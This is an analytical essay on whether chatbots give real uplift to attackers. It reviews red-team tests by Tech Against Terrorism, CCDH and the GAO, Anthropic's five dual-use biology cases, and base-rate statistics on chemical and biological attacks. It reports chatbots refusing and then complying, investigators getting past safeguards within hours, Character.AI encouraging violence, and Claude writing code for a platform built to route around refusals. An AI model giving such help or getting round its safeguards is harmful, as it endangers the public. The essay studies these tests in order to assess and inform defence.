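OpenAI has defended itself over both the Las Vegas and Florida State attacks by pointing out that ChatGPT provided facts, and over Las Vegas it added that the facts were public. The full argument is that the attacker wanted a piece of information, that it was available without a chatbot, and that he would have found it and acted the same way without one. A company can prove the second claim by pointing to a web page, but proving the third requires evidence about the particular attacker's skill and persistence.

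The defence has some independent support. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the U.S. Congress, got attack plans from four chatbots. It wrote that the details were "not novel" and that many were on the internet, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). That fits the conclusion of *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, *CTC Sentinel*, 2026) that generative AI mainly makes terrorists more efficient.

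Critics reply that a chatbot can help an attacker even if every fact it gives is public, because it can assemble scattered information, correct the user's mistakes and encourage him. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley contrasts an old bomb-making manual available online with a model that privately recreates the manual, adds technical data and then coaches the reader. The GAO found that the chatbots could also suggest ideas that basic research would not readily have turned up.

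A rough calculation shows how assembly could matter when every fact is public. Suppose an attack requires 20 separate pieces of knowledge, and a person working alone has a 95 percent chance of finding and understanding each of them. His chance of getting all 20 is about 36 percent. If a model raises the chance for each piece to 99 percent, his chance of getting them all is about 82 percent. For an attack that requires only two pieces, the model would raise his chance from about 90 to 98 percent. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each piece is independent of the others.)

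On this reasoning, the public-information defence is strong for a shooting or stabbing, because the attacker needs to know very little, and weaker for a complicated weapon. The attacks by individuals who used chatbots were mostly simple, so the chatbots' help in assembling information probably added little. Correction and encouragement could have mattered more, because even a simple attack can depend on a working gun or on the attacker's resolve.

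However, a chatbot can help an attacker without changing the outcome. A friend who drives a man somewhere has helped him, even if he would otherwise have taken the bus. If the friend knew that the man was going there to kill somebody, most people would still blame the friend, and criminal law often takes a similar view of accomplices. The critics' reply is therefore a good argument that a company can bear some responsibility for what its chatbot did, but it doesn't show that the victims would have lived without the chatbot's help.

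### What chatbots provide when testers ask

Several organizations have tested what chatbots will give to someone who seems to be planning an attack. The simplest of these tests is the benchmark Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026. It put English-language questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and gave each model one chance to answer, without follow-up. The questions covered 26 of the about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the organization had listed.

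The published accounts differ on the number of questions. The press release refers to almost 2,500 prompts, *Guardrails Under Test* to nearly 2,500 graded responses, and DW to more than 2,300 requests. There were probably about 90 different prompts, since 27 models answering 90 prompts each would produce about 2,400 responses.

Models refused outright in 57 percent of cases and answered at least in part in the other 43 percent. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find, so roughly one in ten contained an answer that added nothing useful. In 15 percent of all responses, the model first refused and then gave the content anyway.

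The models' answers depended heavily on the subject of the request, and also on its stated purpose. They refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons or acquiring firearms, the kinds of weapon most of the individual attackers used. They complied 17 percent of the time when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 percent of the time when the same technical request came with a research purpose. The overall figure of a third therefore depends on the mix of subjects and purposes the testers chose.

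It also includes two open-weight models from which third parties had removed the safety training. These complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts and all of those compliant answers counted as usable, the two models account for about seven percentage points of the total, and the figure for the other 25 would be about 27 percent.

For each prompt, software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and the testers graded how much the model's answer added. This is better than counting refusals, because an answer that repeats public information gets no credit. But no person did the searching or tried to use the answers. The grades could therefore understate how much the model would help a confused or impatient attacker, who might find less than the software did, and overstate how much it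 would help an attacker with six months to prepare, who might find more.

By this standard, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine of them gave instructions that the testers judged accurate and usable. One answer out of dozens is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves, but an attacker might need only one accurate answer.

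Hadley calls every figure in the benchmark a lower bound because a real user can ask again after a refusal. That is fair as a claim about what the models would disclose to a persistent user. It doesn't follow that the figures are also a lower bound on the models' effect on real attacks, because a user can get a good answer and still fail, or may not have needed the answer at all.

Testers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit organization, and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys between November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They tried ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland, as The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports. In each scenario, they first asked two questions suggesting that the boy was troubled and interested in violence,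 then two about targets and weapons. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* gives a total of 720 outputs, with each combination of chatbot and scenario tried twice. That total fits if the testers scored only the answers to the last two questions.

The chatbots helped users with American accounts 76 percent of the time and refused 20 percent of the time. Eight of the ten gave guidance on weapons or targets in more than half of their answers, and Meta AI and Perplexity helped in all 18 scenarios. Claude did best, refusing 49 times out of 72. CCDH's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, describes Claude and Snapchat's My AI as having "consistently refused", which overstates Claude's refusal rate of about two-thirds. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, which was among the eight that usually helped. If that is right, the safeguards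 around a model can matter as much as the model itself.

The questions Gizmodo reprints are short and plain, and come from someone who openly wants revenge. They give little support to OpenAI's objection that the testers used adversarial tactics to get around its safeguards. A better objection is that much of what the testers asked for, such as a map of a school, is easy to find. The test therefore shows more about whether chatbots stop helping when a series of questions points towards violence than about whether they give out rare information.

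In the test, most of the chatbots gave help without urging the user to be violent, but Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, actively encouraged violence in seven instances. The test is also limited as evidence about encouragement, because four questions cannot reproduce a conversation that lasts for months, like those in Pirkkala and Tumbler Ridge. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that the Christchurch Call Foundation and a Canadian organization are developing to simulate conversations with a risk of radicalization. The benchmark should come closer to testing whether chatbots strengthen a user's intention.

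The GAO's investigators were the most persistent testers. In spring 2026, without telling the companies, they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which the agency had identified as the four most-used platforms. They randomly assigned two to help plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Safeguards interrupted the investigators on every platform, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. In its report, published on November 18, the GAO withheld the prompts and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

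The investigators then checked the information by consulting experts and visiting the sites. A bomb squad commander confirmed that one of the devices would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. The GAO called the plans "largely viable" but found mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked barriers and a date on which no event was scheduled. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who oversaw the work, told Cybernews that the two platforms in the bombing tests were free of hallucinations. He may have meant only the instructions for the device, since only those two platforms suggested exact dates and the wrong date must therefore have come from one of them. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that the agency did not test every instruction or judge whether an attack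 would succeed.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the finished plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. This weakens the test as evidence that chatbots can assemble a plan themselves, and that claim is a large part of the reply to the defence that the information is already public. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added. The GAO pointed to the explanation of its methods and said that ChatGPT had provided information that an attacker could use.

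OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. By its own count, only three of the original responses had broken its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Nobody outside the company has checked this. Even if the count is right, a user can still build part of a dangerous plan from answers that each look harmless.

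### Why these tests show availability and not uplift

Anthropic objected that the GAO had not established what its investigators could have done without a model, and so had not measured uplift. The GAO answered that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. It also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results could not support comparisons between platforms.

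The objection is correct, and it is a problem for the GAO's most quoted finding, that plans which "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI. The GAO did not time anyone doing the same work with a search engine. The finding may still be a reasonable estimate by experienced investigators. But their experience makes the 12 hours hard to apply to an attacker, who might have taken longer to get past the safeguards or to recognize which answers were wrong. The GAO said that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

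The GAO set out to find whether the chatbots would provide such information at all, and Anthropic's objection does not address that question. The company did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says the company asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results.

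All of these tests measure availability, meaning how often a chatbot provides something an attacker might want. Uplift can be small even when availability is high. Suppose a chatbot answers every question from 100 people who want to attack a crowd with a knife. If 95 of them could have carried out the attack without advice, the chatbot enabled at most five of the attacks. Uplift can also be large when availability is low, because a model that refuses 99 requests out of 100 could still enable an attack that depends on the one answer it gives.

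The tests could rule out uplift from a chatbot if it refused every dangerous request, however the user phrased it and however often he tried, because it would then give an attacker no information. None of the widely used chatbots came close to this when tested. Only controlled experiments can show how much the information they provide helps an attacker.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's report, said it made clear that the threat to public safety "is no longer theoretical". The chatbots did provide information, but the GAO did not study any attackers, so its report does not show whether such information has made a real attack possible.

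### What record would settle a real case

To determine whether a chatbot made a difference, investigators would need the provider's complete log, including times, refusals and any second account, because the history visible on the attacker's phone may be incomplete. In the GAO's test, two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. Investigators would also need the attacker's searches, downloads, purchases, notes and messages to other people, which show what he already knew and who else was helping him.

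None of the published cases comes close to the following hypothetical one. Suppose these records show that a man's device failed three times, that he spent a month searching for the cause, and that he asked two acquaintances who could not help. A chatbot then identifies the fault. The device works the next day, and a week later he kills sixty people with it. Police find the chatbot's correction in the remains of the device, and he had no other weapon. He might still have solved the problem himself in the second month, but most people would accept that the deaths depended on the model.

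A similar record for intention would have to show the person abandoning the attack before talking to a chatbot. For example, he might tell a friend he has given up the idea and sell his gun, then talk to a chatbot through the night and buy another gun in the morning. The content of the conversation would matter as much as its timing, because he might have changed his mind again for reasons he never typed.

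An attacker who survives can describe how the chatbot influenced him, but he may have reason to exaggerate if he hopes for a lighter sentence, and the company has reason to understate the chatbot's influence. If the attacker dies, only records remain, and they may not show what he knew before he used the chatbot. Even in the GAO's test, where the investigators knew what they had contributed and had no such reason to exaggerate, OpenAI disputed how much of the plan had come from ChatGPT.

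## Chemical and biological misuse found so far

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in which an AI model helped the attacker kill or injure many people. The public record includes users who asked chatbots about poisons and pathogens, two sets of poisoning allegations, and trained scientists who used a model for research that could also serve a weapons programme. None of these people is known to have made a weapon capable of causing mass casualties.

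It is fairly certain that no large attack has occurred, because dozens of deaths from a nerve agent or an engineered pathogen would be hard to miss, although the deliberate release of a virus that already circulates could pass for a natural outbreak. It is much less certain that there have been no smaller attacks or failed plots involving AI. Police who arrest somebody with a home-made toxin may never look at his chatbot account, and national reporters may not notice a local court filing that mentions a chatbot. AI involvement often went unnoticed in the incidents Varga examined, and there is no obvious reason toxin cases would differ.

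The two poisoning allegations, from Wisconsin and North Carolina, each involve a single victim, so neither would be a mass-casualty attack even if proven. Poisoning one person is also much simpler than making and spreading a chemical weapon, so these cases are poor evidence of whether a model could help with the harder task.

### Requests about poisons and pathogens

Most of what is known about requests to ChatGPT concerning biological weapons and poisons comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which several European outlets relayed. Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT* reports that after an update to ChatGPT in summer 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked it about making and using these weapons and poisons. ChatGPT gave step-by-step instructions. OpenAI employees said some of the answers were simple enough for a high-school biology student to follow,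 and biologists and terrorism experts considered some alarmingly accurate.

Mediafax, citing the *WSJ*, gives examples from early 2026. One user wanted to alter the measles virus so that the vaccine would not stop an outbreak. Another asked how to make ricin, a potent poison, and mentioned killing their parents. ChatGPT answered both. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities.

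Of these cases, the ricin request most resembles a plot, because the user mentioned a weapon and intended victims. It could also have been a joke or a test of the chatbot, and nothing published indicates that the user made any poison. Even if the user had killed both parents, the attack would not have met the US federal definition of a mass killing, which requires at least three deaths.

According to Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*, OpenAI told the Journal that it reports only immediate and credible risks to other people. This is essentially the test it had applied to Van Rootselaar's first account. American law does not generally require AI companies to report users who ask about weapons, though members of both parties in Congress have proposed bills that would require it.

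Someone who asks a chatbot about a weapon may have an innocent reason. Users also asked Claude, Gemini and Grok about biological weapons, and people familiar with those exchanges told the Journal they could not tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or only testing the chatbots. Hundreds of users asking about poisons could therefore include very few who intend to poison anyone.

OpenAI says that in 2025 it built a system to identify users who might be trying to develop biological weapons. The volume of requests makes this difficult. Digi24 reports that ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion a day. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the system wrongly flagged one harmless request in a million, and 500 dangerous users each made ten requests over a year. The system would raise about 2,500 false alarms a day and find at most about 14 dangerous requests, so reviewers would have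 to read roughly 180 false alarms for every real one. A reviewer might reasonably ban an account on such evidence but hesitate to send the police to someone's home.

### Dual-use research

Research is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Scientists who learn which mutations help a bird virus infect mammals can warn health officials when those mutations appear in nature, but somebody could also use the findings to create a dangerous strain. Several countries tried to make a weapon of botulinum toxin, which doctors now use in tiny doses, as Botox, to treat migraines and wrinkles.

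The most disputed kind is gain-of-function research, in which scientists genetically alter an organism to give it a new property or strengthen an existing one. Increasing a virus's ability to spread can make it more dangerous, though the scientists may be doing so to develop a vaccine.

The purpose of a request for help with a virology experiment is usually unclear, unlike that of a request for bomb-making instructions, which is often obvious. A vaccine developer and a weapons developer might ask for the same analysis in the same words. The scientist may not even know the purpose, so a user's honest description of a project isn't enough to establish whether it is harmless. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them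 what the programme was for.

### The five cases Anthropic published

The September 2026 report that described the missile software in Yemen also described five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic calls them working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld the names of their institutions and countries. According to an NBC News report that Common Dreams quotes, Anthropic suspected government or military ties, a concealed location, or both in all five cases.

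The first case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on how well chikungunya spreads and evades the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause severe pain for months. Judging by the application, the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

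Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists secret access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer also set up a competitor's model to answer sensitive requests that Claude would refuse, and Claude wrote much of the code for a later version of this setup. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days.

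The chikungunya project also continued, and Claude helped edit its research write-ups, from which Anthropic infers that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. The write-ups described the changes to the virus mostly as losses of function. This could mean that the project was safer than the proposal had suggested or that someone had chosen wording that made it sound safer, and Anthropic does not determine which.

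In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease outside the lungs and airways. Related viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections. They do not yet spread efficiently from person to person, and a strain that did would be extremely dangerous.

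The plan was at a very early stage, although the researcher's data suggested that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest. Anthropic describes Claude's help as mainly clerical and estimates that the uplift was limited. But by its account, that help included suggesting and designing studies, which most people would not call clerical work.

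The third case involved a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5. In about an hour, a customer of an unauthorized reseller used it to draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The research was for a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities and concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The applicants proposed to find genes that help the virus disable immune defences, and to confirm that removing one of them made the virus less harmful to mice. Because the work focused on weakening the virus, Anthropic's filters did not block it.

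Claude's intellectual contribution was probably largest in this case, since it supplied much of the scientific plan for the grant application. The experiment itself would still need funding, trained people and a suitable laboratory. Virologists also write grant applications without AI, so the most likely effect was to save the applicant time.

The last two cases concerned toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom components from several groups of animals, and then to build software to optimize them. The stated goal was new medicines, including painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also covered components that could paralyse. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme and asked Claude to help write quarterly progress reports. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions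 of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. Anthropic treats this as concealment, though a scientist might also do this to protect unpublished results.

Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from regions where it does not offer the service. Its biological filter had let most of the work through because the company designed it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A scientist doing the same toxin research in a permitted country might have kept the account. The headline of Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, therefore fits the chikungunya application much better than the toxin research, which went largely unhindered until the bans.

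The five cases also cannot show how common such research is among Claude's users, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate the problem. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

### Trained researchers and lone novices

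Most warnings about AI and biological weapons concern a novice who wants to kill people but, unlike these scientists, lacks the knowledge. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes the threshold that led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, which concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them.

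The scientists in Anthropic's report already had the knowledge, along with colleagues and, in some cases, high-containment laboratories and probably virus samples. What a model can add for them is mostly speed. If 80 out of 100 expert teams would complete a difficult project without a model, the model can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points. If only one novice in 100 would succeed alone, there is room for a gain of 99 points, although a model that cannot supply hands-on skill may achieve very little of it. (These numbers are invented too.)

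A small gain for experts could still matter more than a large gain for novices. A well-equipped state laboratory can attempt work that a novice could not begin, and helping a weapons programme finish a year earlier is harmful even if it would have succeeded anyway. But these scientists appear to work within institutions that direct their work, and nothing published suggests that any of them wanted to attack anyone. If one of their viruses escaped and killed thousands, Claude would have played some part in those deaths, but the escape would be an accident rather than misuse.

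Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 with novices in mind. In the September 2026 report, the company writes that tests of Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models, clearly put them "well below the threshold" of meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous research. Both judgements can be right, because a model may help a novice without being much use to an expert.

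Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about sophisticated users for its current models. The models can assist with a range of complex scientific tasks, and the company considers the evidence uncertain, so it launched recent models, particularly Claude Fable 5, with filters that restrict a wide range of dual-use questions. Anthropic's statement is not a finding that the models help experts make weapons, but the change is important because the earlier assurance covered the kind of user who appears in the five cases.

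CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic's report uses that phrase to describe laboratory-style tests of the models. Those tests can show what a model is able to do, but not whether anybody would use it for weapons. The cases show that scientists used Claude for sensitive research, but nobody measured how much Claude improved or sped up the research.

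### Criticism and the problem of checking

Some biologists think Anthropic made ordinary science sound sinister. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* reports that Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many, and perhaps all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology. Researchers often study how mutations that have already appeared in nature change a virus's behaviour, which can help them understand how the virus causes disease or how to treat it.

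Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity specialist at George Mason University, questioned whether the users' hidden locations were significant. Scientists in a country where Claude is unavailable have an obvious reason to disguise where they are, because AI has become an important research tool. Military funding is not in itself suspicious either, since armies have to protect their soldiers from disease.

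These objections are strong against any claim that the scientists were building weapons, but Anthropic does not make that claim. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, went well beyond what the company says it knows when he called the cases "chilling examples" of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The objections are weaker against Anthropic's narrower claim that scientists with ties to states of concern are covertly using its models for research that could be dangerous.

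Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. To judge whether the chikungunya project was alarming, a virologist would want to know which changes the researchers planned, in what strain, and at which institution. Anthropic withheld such details, partly because naming the scientists or their laboratories could harm people who may have done nothing wrong. That is a good reason, but withholding the details means that only Anthropic's interpretation is based on the full conversations.

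Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before publication and took its findings seriously. This offers limited reassurance, because reviewing a company's report is different from reading the conversations behind it. Anthropic also has the same conflicts of interest as in the Yemeni case, with more money at stake. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story in Business Standard, noted that the biological findings had met some scepticism and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

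Comparison with other companies would help, but Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that its platform might have been misused to develop biological weapons. The Journal's findings about ChatGPT cover a similar subject, but they came from reporters and their sources and mostly concern what users asked. OpenAI and Google can see their own users' conversations, as Anthropic can. If the chikungunya researchers sent their refused requests to a competitor, that competitor's records may reveal more than Anthropic's.

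Governments may know more than they have published. Mediafax reports that since the Biden administration, White House and Defense Department officials have discussed whether AI could become a practical guide to biological weapons, but these discussions are not evidence of actual misuse. In the venom case, Anthropic cites international assessments of countries' compliance with arms-control commitments. These raise concerns about the country's work on that class of toxins and its use of AI for biological weapons. They make the company's suspicion more reasonable but do not link the researcher to a weapons programme.

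Critics and supporters of the disclosure also disagree about what should follow. Weber wants companies to give only trusted researchers access to models this capable in biology, and Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about its most advanced biological capabilities. Restricting access would also burden legitimate scientists. According to Dnews, Andersen said Claude may block even a request to compare the genomes of two strains of Ebola. Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London think governments should help regulate access, and David Gillum of Arizona State University asks how much power private companies should have over which research AI may support.

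Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic but did not work on the report, wants companies to keep publishing real cases. She also warns that people may be overestimating how useful current models are for biological misuse. The five cases are consistent with both views. The models did a good deal of writing and planning, but nobody outside the laboratories knows what, if anything, the experiments produced.

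## What the absence of a chemical or biological attack shows

People disagree about what the lack of a mass-casualty chemical or biological attack shows. The answer depends partly on how often such attacks happened before chatbots existed, how long capable models have been available, and how likely outsiders are to find out that an attacker used one.

### When silence counts as evidence

The absence of an event is evidence against a hypothesis if the event would probably have happened and been noticed had the hypothesis been true. For example, residents of a town whose river has flooded about once every ten years might fear that new building upstream has tripled the risk. Two years without a flood wouldn't settle the matter, because that is common at either rate. If they had feared a flood every month, two years without one would prove them wrong. But if nobody lived close enough to see the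 river, a lack of reports would show nothing in either case.

Bayes' theorem puts this into a formula for comparing two hypotheses, A and B:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

Here A is the hypothesis that AI has left the rate of attacks unchanged, B is the hypothesis that AI has multiplied it, and the evidence is a run of years without an attack. Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence should barely change anyone's mind. People can reasonably start from different odds because they weigh the tests of chatbots differently, but anyone who accepts the same rates of attack under A and B has to accept the same ratio.

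### How often such attacks happened before chatbots

The calculation needs a base rate, meaning how often these attacks happened before AI could have played any part in them. There are few cases to estimate it from.

In September 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. They made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital, but nobody died.

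Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with its own laboratories, released anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 and hurt no one. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 (an eighth victim died years later) and, by the usual count, 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands more went to hospital after the subway attack.

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax sent to American journalists and politicians killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, had sent the letters. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and people still dispute his guilt.

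That makes four attacks that each killed or sickened at least 20 people in the 39 years from 1984 to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rate is about one attack a decade.

With only four attacks, the rate is uncertain, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.26 a year. Starting the count in the year of an attack also inflates the rate. If the count starts in 1970 instead, the same four attacks give 0.075 a year. One cult carried out two of the four within nine months, so those two were hardly independent. About 21 years passed after the anthrax letters without another attack of this kind, which would have had only a 12 percent chance if the rate had been 0.1 a year throughout.

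The estimated rate depends as much on which attacks are counted as on the statistics. The list leaves out attacks in wars, such as the chlorine bombs insurgents used in Iraq in 2007 and the mustard agent Islamic State later fired. It also leaves out ordinary crimes. In 2002 a man in Nanjing, China, poisoned the food at a rival's shop and killed around 40 people, more than Aum Shinrikyo killed with sarin. Including cases like these could raise the rate to 0.3 a year or higher. Counting only biological attacks that killed at least three people leaves just the anthrax letters, or about 0.03 a year. None of the biological attacks on the list killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the figure in the California and New York laws, assuming that the seriously injured in the Rajneeshee attack were the 45 people treated in hospital.

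Small biological attacks have been several times as common as attacks that harmed many people. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) counts 33 biological attacks of any size between 1970 and 2019, or 0.66 a year, in the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile mainly from press reports. Those attacks killed nine people and injured 806, and most of the injured were victims of the Rajneeshees. The count of 33 is also rough, because the database covers only violence with a political, economic, religious or social aim and can list a single letter campaign as several incidents.

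### The calculation

Let λ be the base rate of attacks per year, T the number of years and u the factor by which AI has multiplied the rate. The expected number of attacks is then uλT. To get the chance of none, divide the period into n very short intervals, each with a chance uλT/n of an attack. The chance that all of them pass quietly is (1 − uλT/n)^n, and as the intervals get shorter this approaches

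chance of no attack = exp(−uλT)

The formula assumes that attacks occur independently and at a steady rate.

With λ = 0.1 and T = 2, the chance of no attack is 0.82 if AI has changed nothing (u = 1), 0.55 if it has tripled the rate (u = 3) and 0.14 if it has increased the rate tenfold (u = 10). The likelihood ratio between no change and a threefold increase is 0.82/0.55, or about 1.5, so someone who first thought the two equally likely should now favour no change by three to two. The ratio between no change and a tenfold increase is about 6, which is fairly good evidence against an increase that large.

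If someone starts by giving each of the three possibilities a one-in-three chance, then after two years without an attack they should give 54 percent to no change, 37 percent to a threefold increase and 9 percent to a tenfold one. The threefold increase becomes slightly more probable because it gains some of the probability that the tenfold increase loses, though most of that goes to no change.

On the same numbers, a single attack would prove little. The chance of at least one attack in two years would be 18 percent if the rate of attacks had not changed and 45 percent if it had tripled. An attack next month would therefore raise the odds that the rate had tripled by a factor of only about 2.5, unless investigators also found that the attacker had relied on a model.

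Other values of λ and T give quite different answers:

| Base rate λ (per year) | Years T | No attack if u = 1 | No attack if u = 3 | No attack if u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.17 | less than 0.01 |

The bottom row includes poisonings and wartime attacks, and for that group, years without an attack are decent evidence against even a threefold increase. But those attacks mostly used crude methods that people had managed without expert advice, so their absence would provide little evidence about whether AI helps with more difficult weapons. The top row covers deadly biological attacks, and even if their rate rose tenfold, two years without one would still be more likely than not.

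### The rule of three

If no event occurs in T years, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/T. This bound is the rate r at which the chance of no events in T years, exp(−rT), equals 5 percent, which gives rT = ln 20, or about 3. At any higher rate, that chance would be less than 5 percent.

Two years without an attack give an upper bound of 1.5 attacks a year, which is 15 times the base rate of 0.1. By this standard, two years cannot exclude even a fourteenfold increase. Excluding a u-fold increase takes 3/(uλ) years without an attack. With λ = 0.1, it takes three years to exclude a tenfold increase, ten to exclude a threefold one and 15 to exclude a doubling. With λ = 0.03, it takes 10, 33 and 50 years respectively.

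The rule also applies to the period before AI. No biological attack exceeded the 50-casualty threshold from 1984 to 2022, so the upper bound on the rate of such attacks is 3/39, or about one every 13 years. The true rate could be far lower. Biosecurity specialists worry most about an attack with an engineered pathogen that spreads from person to person. That kind of attack has no base rate to multiply, and a few more years without one give people almost no reason to change their earlier estimates of the risk.

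### Why the clock started late

The relevant period begins in 2025, when the models that led developers to add biological safeguards came out, so it was about a year and a half long by the end of November 2026. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives four years, which looks like strong evidence against a tenfold increase in the table. But nobody claims that the 2022 chatbot made biological attacks ten times as likely.

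T is even shorter for the strongest models because they are recent. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists documents from October 2026 for GPT-6.1 Terra and for an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If a model has been public for two months and λ is 0.1, there is an 85 percent chance of no attack in that time even if the model makes attacks ten times as frequent.

The assumption that u is constant also fails when a technology steadily improves. The expected number of attacks is then the sum of uλ over the years. As an example with invented figures, if AI left the rate unchanged for two and a half years, tripled it for the next year and raised it to ten times the original for the last six months, the expected number of attacks would be 0.1 × (2.5 + 3 + 5), or 1.05. The chance of no attack would be 35 percent, compared with 2 percent if the rate had been ten times higher for all four years.

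Preparing an attack also takes time. Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological and chemical weapons for years before the subway attack. If a plot takes a year to prepare, an attacker who first got useful help in December 2025 would only now be ready, so the lack of an attack since then is not evidence that no such attacker exists.

If there is still no attack by the end of 2030, the sceptic's argument will be much stronger than it is today. Models of the kind that worried developers in 2025 will by then have been available for about five and a half years. With a baseline of 0.1 attacks a year (λ = 0.1), the chance of no attack in that time would be about 19 percent if the rate had tripled, and below 1 percent if it had risen tenfold.

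### Noticing an attack and noticing AI's part in it

The calculation so far assumes that people notice every attack. They would almost certainly notice one that killed dozens, but they have failed to recognise smaller attacks at the time. Health officials first blamed the Oregon outbreak on restaurant workers' hygiene, and investigators took about a year to establish that it was deliberate. Aum's neighbours complained of a smell in 1993, but scientists only confirmed years later that the cult had been spraying anthrax.

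Noticing AI's part in an attack is a separate problem. Let d be the probability that the model's role becomes public, given that it had one. If AI multiplies the rate of attacks by u, it adds (u − 1)λ attacks a year, and

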